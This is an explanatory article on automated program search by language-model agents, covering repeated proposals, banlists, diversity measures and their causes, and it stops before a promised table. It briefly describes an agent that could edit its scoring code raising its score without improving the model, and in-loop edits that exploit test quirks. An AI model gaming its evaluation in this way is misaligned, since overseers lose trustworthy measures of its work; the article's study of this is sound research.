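# Repeated Proposals and Banlists in Automated Search by Language-Model Agents

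## How an automated search proposes changes, and how it comes to repeat itself

Language models can improve a computer program by trial and error. The model suggests a change, a separate program runs the changed version and scores it, and the change stays if the score improves. Engineers leave this loop running unattended for hours or days to find better ways of training neural networks, tune prompts or look for new mathematical constructions. In these searches, the model tends to suggest the same few familiar changes, and it often keeps suggesting them after they have failed. One remedy is a banlist, a short list of failed patterns given to the model before its next suggestion.

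*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that paired a language model with an evaluator, which scored each program the model wrote, and a database of the programs that ran correctly. Each prompt showed the model two stored programs, usually high scorers, and asked for a new version. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples to produce its results, which included a set of 512 points on an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set previously known. To keep the programs from becoming too similar, FunSearch split its database into islands that evolved separately. It periodically emptied the worse-performing half of the islands and restarted each from a copy of a good program on a surviving island.

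AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for algorithms and computing infrastructure, followed in 2025. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) lists both systems among the forerunners of its own. The Carnegie Mellon system edits complete training recipes, meaning the code and settings that turn data into a trained model, and divides the work among agents with different specialities.

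### The autoresearch script

The system that made the method popular, *autoresearch* (2026), is much smaller. It was built by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. It gives a coding agent a small but real training setup and leaves it to experiment overnight. The model and its training code take up 630 lines of Python. Of the three main files, the first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-text instructions, which the human writes.

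Every training run lasts five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), whatever the agent has changed. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. The score does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so a run with a new architecture can be compared with a run that only changed a setting.

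*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a two-day run in which an agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Only one experiment in 35 succeeded, so the record of the run consisted almost entirely of failures. How an agent uses such a record affects how much of its next run it wastes.

Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the older practice of using software to search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods had no language model writing arbitrary code and learning from earlier experiments. AutoML systems mostly use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to pick the next candidate, and random sampling doesn't favour any particular setting. A language model has preferences from its training, which help it skip many poor experiments but also lead it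 to propose the same sensible-looking ones repeatedly.

Researchers soon began using the script as a test bed. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare language-model agents with older optimisers, and *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reimplements it to study how the range of proposals narrows over hundreds of iterations. Karpathy's original follows one agent along one path. He has said that the next step is many agents working in parallel, more like a research community than a single PhD student, and the Carnegie Mellon system is one version of that.

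### Once round the loop

The short log below illustrates the steps. The first four rows come from a sample in the agent instructions for an Apple-silicon version of *autoresearch*. The last three are hypothetical and continue the log.

| Row | Edit | Score (lower is better) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (the starting script) | 1.859 | keep |
| 1 | raise the learning rate to 0.05 | 1.840 | keep |
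| 2 | switch to a different activation function | 1.870 | discard |
| 3 | double the width of the model | none (out of memory) | crash |
| 4 | raise the learning rate to 0.06 | 1.846 | discard |
| 5 | raise the learning rate to 0.07 | 1.858 | discard |
| 6 | raise the learning rate to 0.06 | 1.845 | discard |

The learning rate controls how far training moves the model's weights at each step, and it is one of the first settings people adjust. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training becomes unstable if it is too high.

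Before row 4, the proposer, the language model that suggests the next change, reads the current best and the shared record of earlier trials. The current best is the best-scoring version of the script so far, here the one with the learning rate at 0.05. The record, which Ning and colleagues call the lineage, contains hypotheses, code changes, scores, running times and error messages. In *autoresearch*, it is little more than a table like the one above.

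The proposer then forms a hypothesis, perhaps that the model is still learning too slowly. *Autoresearch* requires only a short description of the idea. The Carnegie Mellon agents must also predict the direction and size of the change in score. The proposer then turns the hypothesis into an edit, which is one proposed change to the script, and submits it. The edit, its run and its score make up one trial. The evaluator that produces the score is outside the file that the agent may change, because an agent that could edit the scoring code could improve its score without improving the model.

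A fixed rule decides what happens to the edit. He and colleagues give it a general form. Write P for the current program, ρ for the edit, P ⊕ ρ for the program with the edit in place, and m for the score, with its sign set so that higher is better. The loop typically keeps the edit if

m(P ⊕ ρ) − m(P) > ε

where ε is an allowance for noise, because two runs of the same code rarely score exactly alike. The score m is the in-loop metric: the number that the search optimises, as opposed to a held-out evaluation that it never sees. A loop with too small an allowance will keep lucky accidents. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started in March 2026, one reader noticed that the last improvement on Karpathy's own chart was a change of random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the random draws in a run, from 42 to 137.

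If the edit passes, P ⊕ ρ becomes the new current best and later edits build on it. If it fails, the agent resets the script to the previous version. The log gains a row either way, and it survives the reset because the instructions keep it out of version control. Then the loop starts again. The sequence of edits the loop produces is the proposal stream.

The reset leads to repeated proposals. After row 4, the script is identical to what it was before row 4. The same model reads it, and whatever made a higher learning rate look like the best idea five minutes earlier is still there. Apart from randomness in the model's output, the only difference is that the lineage is one row longer. Whether the proposer tries something else depends on how much that row changes its choice. In the hypothetical log, the row changes the choice slightly, to a learning rate of 0.07, and two trials later the proposer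 returns to 0.06.

### Canonical edits, re-proposals and banlists

Researchers call raising the learning rate a canonical move, or canonical edit, meaning a familiar change that the model proposes first and often. Karpathy saw this pattern from the start, agreeing in the same Hacker News thread that many of the agent's changes, without special prompting, adjusted existing hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the batch size). There were exceptions, such as an attempt to replace the network's non-linearity, but Karpathy said the models felt "cagy" when a problem was too open-ended. He and colleagues likewise designed their remedy on the premise that a proposer strongly favours edits to the optimiser and the learning rate.

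Ferreira and colleagues compared nine search methods on the task from *autoresearch*, giving each 24 hours of training time, with three repeats. One method, an agent that saw the full trial history but could change only 14 hyperparameters, varied its settings less than any other and settled early into a small region. Over about 289 trials per repeat, it improved the score from about 0.991 to 0.9904, while the best classical optimiser reached 0.9768. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, so these results come from a weaker proposer than the best now available.

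A re-proposal, which is narrower than a canonical edit, is an edit that the proposer suggests after the loop has already tried and rejected it. Row 6 is a re-proposal of row 4. Row 5 is very similar, but it is not strictly a re-proposal because the loop had not tried 0.07. When edits are free-form code, it takes judgement to tell a re-proposal from a new edit. A learning rate of 0.061, for example, is technically new but for practical purposes repeats an earlier edit. *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) gets around this problem by having three open models choose from a catalogue of 40 named edits, so a repeat is the same name chosen again.

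For the log above, a banlist might consist of one line: "learning rates above 0.05, tried three times, no gain." The proposer would see it next to the lineage before row 7. The line adds no information to the log, but it presents the failures as things to avoid, so the proposer doesn't have to draw that conclusion alone. Its wording matters because a ban on only 0.06 and 0.07 would still allow 0.065, while a ban on every change to the learning rate would also rule out lowering it, which nobody has tried.

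This kind of measure is called anti-anchoring, after the heading "Anti-anchoring and crash feedback" in an appendix to the Carnegie Mellon paper of May 2026. The appendix describes agents that keep returning to "high-salience edits" until their proposals narrow towards a few standard changes. To counter this, each agent receives a short banlist of patterns that agents in the same role tried in earlier sessions, and that either failed or made no difference beyond noise. The term also fits measures that serve the same purpose without a list.

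The agents in the appendix return to a type of change that stands out to them, and they may do so from any starting value. This has little to do with anchoring in psychology, where a person's estimate drifts towards a number they saw beforehand, even if the number is irrelevant. Someone who has just seen a high price guesses higher, for example, but no such first number explains the agents' repetition.

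### What a repeated trial costs

A trial that repeats an earlier one uses computing time and mostly returns a result that is already in the log. In *autoresearch*, a repeat takes five minutes on one GPU. Larger searches can lose more. Ning and colleagues, for example, allowed each trial in one task up to ten minutes of training and ten of evaluation on eight H100 GPUs, a maximum of about 2.7 GPU-hours. If the number of trials is fixed, each repeat also leaves one fewer trial for untested ideas.

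In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, between 28% and 63% of the proposers' valid iterations repeated a combination of program version and edit that the loop had already evaluated. These proposers chose from a catalogue of 40 edits, which runs out much sooner than the space of all possible code changes, so the figures do not carry over directly to an agent that writes its own edits.

Repeating a proposal is sometimes useful. An agent may rerun an experiment with a borderline result to find out whether the result was noise, or retry an old idea because the program around it has changed. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models, lists both among the habits of the stronger models. A repeat is wasteful when the program is unchanged and the first result was clear.

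This leaves the questions of why the repetition happens, given that the failures are usually in the record that the proposer reads, and what reduces it. A banlist works through the prompt, so the model can ignore it, while a filter in the code can reject a repeated edit before it runs. A search can also give its agents fresh contexts, separate roles or different starting programs, so that they do not all start from the same idea.

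It is also unclear whether less repetition gives better results. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, random search spread its trials more widely than any other method, but more than half of those trials ran out of memory. Its best score was 0.9873, where lower is better. That beat the narrow agent's 0.9904 but was well behind the 0.9768 achieved by TPE, a standard statistical optimiser that ranged less widely and learned which settings to avoid. Prime Intellect found that almost every model arrived at the same winning ideas, and that the gap between strong and weak models came from how they ran and interpreted their experiments.

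## How the range of proposals is measured

To judge whether a search is narrowing, researchers have to decide when two proposals count as the same. For example, a loop run by He and colleagues to improve a small language model's training accepted five edits between iterations 250 and 290. It lengthened the learning rate's warm-up from 200 steps to 240, lowered an averaging setting in the optimiser from 0.97 to 0.96, changed how long the learning rate decays, lowered the learning rate, and cut the warm-up back to 220 steps. These edits differ as text, because they change different lines and numbers, but as ideas they are all small adjustments to the optimiser or its schedule. In its first 51 iterations, the same run had also accepted a new normalisation layer, a longer context and a change to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

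### Comparing the code

The simplest measure compares the text of the edits. A diff records the lines that an edit adds and removes. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two diffs is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It is usually divided by the length of the longer text, which gives a value between 0, for identical diffs, and 1. For example, "warmup_iters = 200" and "warmup_iters = 240" differ in one character out of 18, a distance of about 0.06. He et al. take the 20 most recently accepted edits and average the distance over all 190 pairs.

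Measuring the distance between proposals by the characters that differ takes little compute and requires no judgement about meaning, but it misses the repetition in the five edits above. A line that changes the warm-up shares few characters with a line that changes the learning rate, so the distance between them is large. The measure can also make a large difference look small, since replacing a plus with a minus changes only one character but may reverse what the program does.

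Other comparisons of code catch more repetition. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, keeping every valid rewrite. They recorded each program and its skeleton, which is the control structure with the specific actions, directions and conditions blanked out. Of 150 chains of rewrites, 71% contained fewer than 100 different programs and 87% fewer than 20 different skeletons, so most of the language models' variety was in the details. An older method that swaps a random part of the program for random new code produced about 270 different programs and 143 different skeletons per chain. The result depended heavily on the prompt and the model, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached as many as 225 skeletons.

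Another option is to check whether deleted code returns. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs from four evolutionary search systems. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the models added were byte-for-byte identical to lines deleted earlier in the same program's lineage. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. An average edit distance would not reveal this, because lines return a median of five iterations after they are deleted, with other edits in between.

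### Clusters and near-duplicates

He and colleagues compare ideas using a one-sentence description of each edit. The proposer writes it along with the code, or a separate model summarises the edit afterwards. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups descriptions that lie close together, and He and colleagues count the clusters that gained a member in the last 20 iterations.

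They set the minimum cluster size at five, and HDBSCAN treats descriptions that fit no cluster as noise. The count therefore measures recurring themes. An idea that the proposer tries once or twice adds nothing to it, and neither would twenty unrelated ideas. The count could fall because the proposer has dropped some themes or because it has moved on to one-off experiments, so a second measure is needed alongside it.

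The near-duplicate rate, which requires no clustering, is the share of proposals whose description exceeds a chosen threshold of similarity to an earlier one. The rate depends strongly on that threshold. In their remedy, He and colleagues make the same comparison with a cosine threshold of 0.85, and they found that 0.95 caught almost nothing. Exact matching needs no threshold but misses trivial variants. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), an experiment on small models that call software tools, blocking a failed call sometimes led the model to make nearly the same call with the arguments reordered or the quotation marks changed. The exact repeat rate was then zero, so the paper also reports a "canonical" rate that counts such variants as repeats. Exact matching is enough for the named edits in Chen and colleagues' catalogue.

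Researchers also average distances between embeddings, and the apparent diversity can depend on which distances they average. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses both the mean distance between all pairs and the mean distance from each output to its nearest neighbour. Suppose ten proposals consist of five unrelated ideas, each proposed twice, with a distance of 1 between unrelated ideas. The mean over all pairs is 0.89, which suggests high diversity. The nearest-neighbour mean is 0, because every proposal has an exact copy.

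Nonsense can also produce high distances. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), training models for diversity increased the distance between runs partly because each run repeated its own meaningless words. In an automated search, the evaluator would reject nonsense code, but nonsense could still raise a distance computed only from the descriptions.

### Entropy over a fixed list of edit types

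Clusters shift as new descriptions arrive, so a fixed list of types makes it easier to compare one part of a run with another. He et al. built their list from 187 edit descriptions in the public logs of other systems. They grouped the descriptions and merged overlapping groups until nine types remained: optimiser, scheduling, architecture, numerical, decoding, data, loss, regularisation and other. They fixed the list before starting their own runs.

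A program assigns each edit to a type by looking for keywords in its description. As a check, a language model labelled 200 edits separately. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The measure is the Shannon entropy of the types among the last 20 accepted edits:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of edits that belong to type i. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. H is 0 if every edit has the same type, and it reaches its maximum, ln 9 or about 2.20 nats, if the nine types are equally common.

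The scheme of He and colleagues simplifies by giving each edit one type, so an edit that changes the architecture and retunes the learning rate to suit it would have to go under one heading. Pelleriti and colleagues used a different list of nine types, including bug fixes, efficiency and hyperparameter tuning, and allowed an edit to have several labels. About 67% of edits received at least two. Entropies from the two lists are therefore not comparable.

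### The effective number of ideas

Entropy in nats is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into an effective number of clusters, exp(H). This is the number of equally common clusters that would have the same entropy. If proposals are spread evenly over K clusters, then H = ln K and exp(H) = K.

Take ten proposals in four clusters. If seven fall into one cluster and one into each of the others,

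H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94, and exp(H) ≈ 2.6.

If they split 3/3/2/2, H is about 1.37 and exp(H) is about 3.9. Both runs contain four ideas, but the first is closer in variety to a run with two or three.

Ecologists count species in the same way, and *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) treats exp(H) as one of a family of measures called Hill numbers. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) apply exp(H) to the factual claims that language models make. They prefer it to plain entropy because a score twice as high corresponds to twice as many equally common claims.

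Values of exp(H) from runs of different lengths are not comparable. A proposer that picks at random from 20 equally likely ideas will typically reach about eight of them in ten proposals. If it proposes six of them once and two twice, exp(H) is 7.6. After 100 proposals, exp(H) will be about 18, although the proposer has not changed. A longer run can also score lower. If the run that split 7/1/1/1 continues with ten more proposals from its largest cluster, exp(H) falls from 2.6 to 1.8. A longer run has more chances both to reach rare ideas and to repeat common ones, and exp(H) combines the two effects.

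Cutting every run to the same number of proposals removes part of the problem. Wright and colleagues explain why some of it remains: a small sample may already contain everything that a narrow source produces, while a broad source still has many rare items that have not appeared. They therefore estimate coverage, the share of the source's output that belongs to categories already seen. With n items, f₁ categories seen once and f₂ seen twice, the estimate is

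coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂).

Coverage is 100% for the 3/3/2/2 run and 70% for the 7/1/1/1 run, so the next proposal in the 7/1/1/1 run has roughly a 30% chance of starting a new cluster. Wright and colleagues then shrink the better-covered samples until coverage is equal, a procedure called rarefaction. The formula assumes independent draws, but each proposal in a search depends on earlier ones, so coverage is only a rough guide there.

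A plain count of clusters does not avoid this problem, because it depends even more on rare ideas. According to *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013), a sample does not allow a robust estimate of the total number of species.

Hill numbers also ignore how similar the categories are, a weakness described in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023). Two clusters about learning rates count as much as one about learning rates and one about data. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares proposals using the Vendi Score, which applies the same exponential formula to the eigenvalues of a table of similarities instead of to cluster shares. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 ideas. The score avoids sharp boundaries between clusters, but it still depends on the embedding model.

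### The narrowing in *Beneath the Diff*

He and colleagues applied their measures to a plain version of the *autoresearch* loop on four tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the proposer. They used three random seeds per task, but five for pretraining. The diversity curves extend to 500 iterations, and most other results are from iteration 300.

To check whether the improvements were real, they scored the programs on tests that the proposer never saw. Each task had two "audit" tests of related abilities. For example, when the loop was tuning a model to follow instructions, they also tested its general knowledge. They used another test, the "blind" test, only once, at the end. The last two columns below show the gain on these tests divided by the gain on the in-loop metric.

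| Task | In-loop metric | In-loop gain | Audit ratio | Blind ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 124-million-parameter model | validation loss | 0.142 nats per token | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Instruction tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model | win rate against a fixed reference | 8.9 points | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | accuracy on school mathematics problems | 11.7 points | 0.38 | 0.35 |
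| Improving the prompts of a 3-billion-parameter model | accuracy on science questions | 9.4 points | 0.49 | 0.46 |

On all four tasks, edit distance stayed almost flat for 500 iterations while the number of active clusters fell by 50 to 70%. On instruction tuning, edit-type entropy fell from 1.76 nats at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, equivalent to a fall from about 5.8 equally common edit types to 3.3. The average edit distance stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, so it would not have revealed this narrowing. The paper also reports an average entropy across the four tasks, but the figures are identical to those for instruction tuning, so 1.18 is secure only for that task.

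The logs show that by iteration 200 of pretraining, 74% of accepted edits changed the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. Late in the reasoning task, 61% of accepted edits were variants of two ideas, raising the sampling temperature and adding a loss term for arithmetic. Descriptions also became more similar to published research. He and colleagues compared them with 1.1 million abstracts from before 2024, and on instruction tuning the average similarity to the closest abstract rose from 0.60 to 0.72. This similarity score is a weak measure of familiarity, since its correlation with human ratings of novelty was only −0.47.

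Less than half of each in-loop gain carried over to the audit tests. In instruction tuning, the win rate rose from 38.4% to 47.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 35.0%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 29.0% to 33.6%.

A ratio below 1 may mean only that the tests measure different things. He and colleagues therefore tried 12 edits from published training recipes, whose average ratio was 0.93, and eight edits designed to help only on the in-loop metric, whose average was 0.11. The ratio can clearly distinguish the two kinds. However, pretraining is the only task on which they tried both. They also tried the published edits on reasoning, and the others on instruction tuning and prompts.

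The pattern also appeared in other settings, mostly on instruction tuning. Aider, an open-source coding agent, writes its edits in a different format. Its edit distance was higher, at 0.74, but its entropy ended at 1.22 nats and its audit ratio at 0.48. The range of proposals from GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B also narrowed, and Llama's narrowed the most. These proposers are older than the best models now available. In a small trial outside machine learning, the agent tried to speed up a log-analysis program, and the number of clusters fell from 11 to 5 over 150 iterations.

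The range of proposals did not recover in a longer run. After 1,000 iterations on instruction tuning, entropy had fallen to 0.94 nats, or about 2.6 effective types, and the audit ratio was 0.31. The appendix reports only one seed for this run, so the result is better evidence that the narrowing can continue than of how far it usually goes.

### How much the measures depend on their settings

Researchers have reason to distrust any single measure of the range of proposals. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that embeddings can confuse wording with meaning and that results vary with the embedding model and the threshold. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the correlation between surface measures and semantic entropy varied across datasets.

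He and colleagues tested these choices on the instruction-tuning runs. With the original settings, the number of clusters fell by 68% between the early and final parts of the run. With two other summarising models, it fell by 66% and 70%. When they changed the embedding model, the minimum cluster size or the clustering algorithm, it fell by between 62% and 71%.

The choice of type list had a larger effect on the size of the entropy drop, but did not change its direction. The drop was 0.42 nats with four types, 0.58 with nine and 0.79 with 17. It averaged 0.51 across lists with randomly drawn boundaries. Human labels for 300 edits also gave a drop of 0.51, and agreed with the keyword program's labels at a kappa of 0.81.

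All these variants reanalyse the same runs, and nearly all of them, including the human labels, rely on the written descriptions. If a model describes two different edits in the same stock phrase, a different clustering algorithm will not separate them. One check instead used a program to search the code for changes to the optimiser and learning-rate schedule. It found them in 71% of late pretraining edits, close to the 74% found using the descriptions, so the narrowing is probably not only a habit of phrasing.

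### Which proposals enter the count

An agent may consider several hypotheses and submit only one. These measures omit the hypotheses it doesn't submit, so a narrow range of proposals does not prove that the model had few ideas. The edit-distance and entropy figures in *Beneath the Diff* omit even more, because they include only accepted edits. If small optimiser adjustments pass the test more often than architectural changes, accepted edits will look less varied than proposals. A window of the last 20 accepted edits may also cover a long time. In the two-day *autoresearch* run that Kahn describes, it would include all the run's successes.

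Filtering before evaluation also makes the completed experiments differ from what the models proposed. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses a 27-day search in which two language models designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam video. The search generated 42,042 candidate configurations, removed near-duplicates, gave some others low priority, and completed 10,469. Any measure of the completed experiments therefore reflects the filter and the scheduler as well as the models.

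Li's search also did not narrow steadily. The entropy of its configurations was about 2.8 after 400 experiments, fell to 0.8 by 800 and rose to 3.8 by 1,800. Li attributes the recovery to prompts that periodically required more diversity. The exact figures are doubtful because Li defines entropy over every experiment since the start. Under that definition, even 400 identical experiments could not have lowered the entropy from 2.8 to below 1.4. The curve probably uses a shorter window that Li does not state.

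### Narrowing and overfitting

In the instruction-tuning runs, the gap between in-loop and audit gains more than tripled between iterations 60 and 300, while entropy fell. He et al. take this as a sign that narrowing contributes to overfitting, because the proposer settles on small edits that reliably raise the in-loop score whether or not they improve the model. But any two quantities that drift steadily over a run will be correlated, even if neither affects the other.

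The influence could also run the other way. Once a search has used up the large improvements, the edits that still pass may be the ones that exploit quirks of the in-loop test. If those are mostly small adjustments, the range of accepted edits will narrow even if the proposer's suggestions are as varied as before.

Some evidence separates narrowing from overfitting. Most of the chains in Gurkan and colleagues' work narrowed even though they had no score to overfit. In *Beneath the Diff*, one comparison method undid changes when an outside test showed too large a gap. This reduced overfitting considerably but narrowing only a little. Edits chosen at random from a fixed list had audit ratios of 0.74 to 0.81, but they gained only about half as much in the loop, so they may have overfitted less because they optimised less.

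Overfitting also occurs in systems that filter for novelty. ShinkaEvolve, for example, rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored its programs on the private tests of a programming contest. On one problem, its public score had improved while its rating on the private tests had dropped by 1,610 points.

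## Why agents return to the same few edits

Some of the repetition comes from the proposer's training, which makes some edits much more probable than others before the search begins. The record in the prompt and the rule that decides which edits to keep can add to it. In a few systems, researchers also train the proposer on the search's scores, which further narrows the range of edits it proposes.

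### Typical answers

A language model can put most of its probability on one or two answers to an open-ended question. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and hammer 95% of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with the first answers that American students gave in an older study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'.

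An agent looking for a change that might lower the loss faces a similar choice, with many reasonable answers and a prompt that doesn't single one out. Random sampling may not vary its proposals much. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice between options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. On some prompts, the gap between options exceeded 14 nats, meaning one was over a million times as probable as another. Doubling the sampling temperature from its usual value of 1 would still leave a ratio of about 1,100 to one. Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help either, since it made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models for which Parikh could switch it off.

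Different models also tend to give the same answers, so switching models may not change the proposals much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported this for longer responses to real users' questions. The study tested more than 70 models, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), whose researchers led the work.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect is smaller than first reported. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, whose embeddings have a median similarity of about 0.11. The reanalysis used a stricter baseline of answers to the same question that express different ideas. These had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 threshold that the original paper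 treated as convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Parikh's results avoid this problem because one-word answers can be checked for exact matches.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. Of 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the responses that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was only 1.86. Some responses used glaciers, candles or pickpockets, so the models could still produce rarer ideas.

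One explanation for this concentration is the human ratings that developers use to train chat models. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of ratings, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that was more probable under a base model, meaning a model before any such training.

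*Verbalized Sampling* expresses the bias as an extra term in the reward r that a response y to a prompt x receives:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and α is the weight of the bias. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among responses of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities become

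π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which increases the share of answers that were already common. Suppose a base model gives three equally good edits probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, γ is 4, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, so their figures show that the bias exists but do not give γ for a whole edit.

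The sharpening is easiest to see when the answers are equally good. Edits to a training script differ in quality, but a proposer often can't tell which of several plausible edits will work before the loop runs them, so it could easily choose the most familiar one. This is inferred from ratings of chat responses, which did not involve choosing between code changes.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows the answers most. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the narrowing to the penalty term, which it says makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved diversity and training on preferences then reduced it. Parikh found that fine-tuning on examples had the larger effect. In one open 32-billion-parameter model, the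 share of answers matching the most common answer across all 105 models rose from 23% to 54% after that stage, and only to 57% by the end of training. But the base model already favoured many of these answers. Among about six leading candidates per category, it gave the common answer the highest probability in 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage differs between model families, and that some models' answers are too varied.

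In automated search, the most direct sign of a built-in preference is that Chen and colleagues' models still favoured rejected edits when the prompt no longer included the history.

### What the prompt shows

Once the loop is running, the prompt also contains the current program and the lineage. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a log with eight learning-rate edits plausibly continues with a ninth. To search well, the proposer has to treat the log as evidence and sometimes try an option that has no good results yet, to learn about it.

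*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) tested this ability with bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The only set-up that explored well combined GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning and a history that the researchers' code had condensed into summary statistics for each option. In many other runs, the model gave up on the best option early and never tried it again.

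Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models on a different task. Each agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of documents about invented people and organisations. One chain of documents led to the answer, and another was a dead end. In some trials, Xiao and Yu gave the agent a history of ten searches along the dead end. In others, they gave it ten searches of almost the same length that had returned irrelevant documents. They recorded whether, within 12 tool calls, the agent reached the chain that led to the answer.

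Eight of the nine models switched to the productive documents less often after the dead-end history than after the irrelevant one. The difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 at 15, and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. Qwen3-Next switched in every trial without a history, in 87% of trials after the irrelevant history and in 23.5% after the dead end. A longer prompt therefore explains only 13 points of its 76.5-point drop from the trials without a history.

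These histories differ from the log of an automated search in that they had no scores or "discard" labels and came with a prompt to continue from where the agent had left off. A log that clearly marks each failure may hinder an agent less.

Whether the prompt attributed the earlier searches to the agent or to another assistant made no detectable difference. If the same is true of search logs, other agents' failures could hold back an agent that reads a shared lineage as much as its own failures do. People seem to differ, since psychologists have linked persisting in a losing course of action to feeling responsible for it.

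A closer human parallel is design fixation. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith showed some designers an example before they began work, and those designers tended to reproduce its features, including its flaws. An agent that reads the current best program before each proposal is in a similar situation, although it also needs the program to edit it.

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use "fixation" more broadly in *IDEAFix*, to mean the way familiar patterns and prior knowledge limit new ideas. They gave five language models 81 design problems, with prompts based on methods people use to escape fixation, such as brainstorming. They also tried prompts that asked a model to sort its ideas into categories and then find ideas outside them. Simple prompts made the ideas more original, but different models still produced similar ideas.

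### The keep-or-discard rule

Keeping an edit only if it beats the current best is greedy hill-climbing, which favours small, safe edits. A slightly different learning rate can improve a finished recipe at once, but a new architecture may need a different learning rate before it beats the old one, and the loop removes it after a single run. The loop also rejects two edits that fail separately but would work together. The log then tends to contain small edits that succeeded and large ones that failed, which encourages the proposer to suggest another small edit.

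*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent's work under this rule at University College Dublin. Over ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours, the agent ran roughly 100 experiments on the design of an image classifier. It changed one thing at a time and logged the motivation and result of each experiment. The classifier was a transformer whose attention mechanism could relate the channels of an image's internal representation to each other, but not the positions in the image. Because of this unusual constraint, the standard recipes did not directly apply.

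The agent began with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The table divides that work into four parts.

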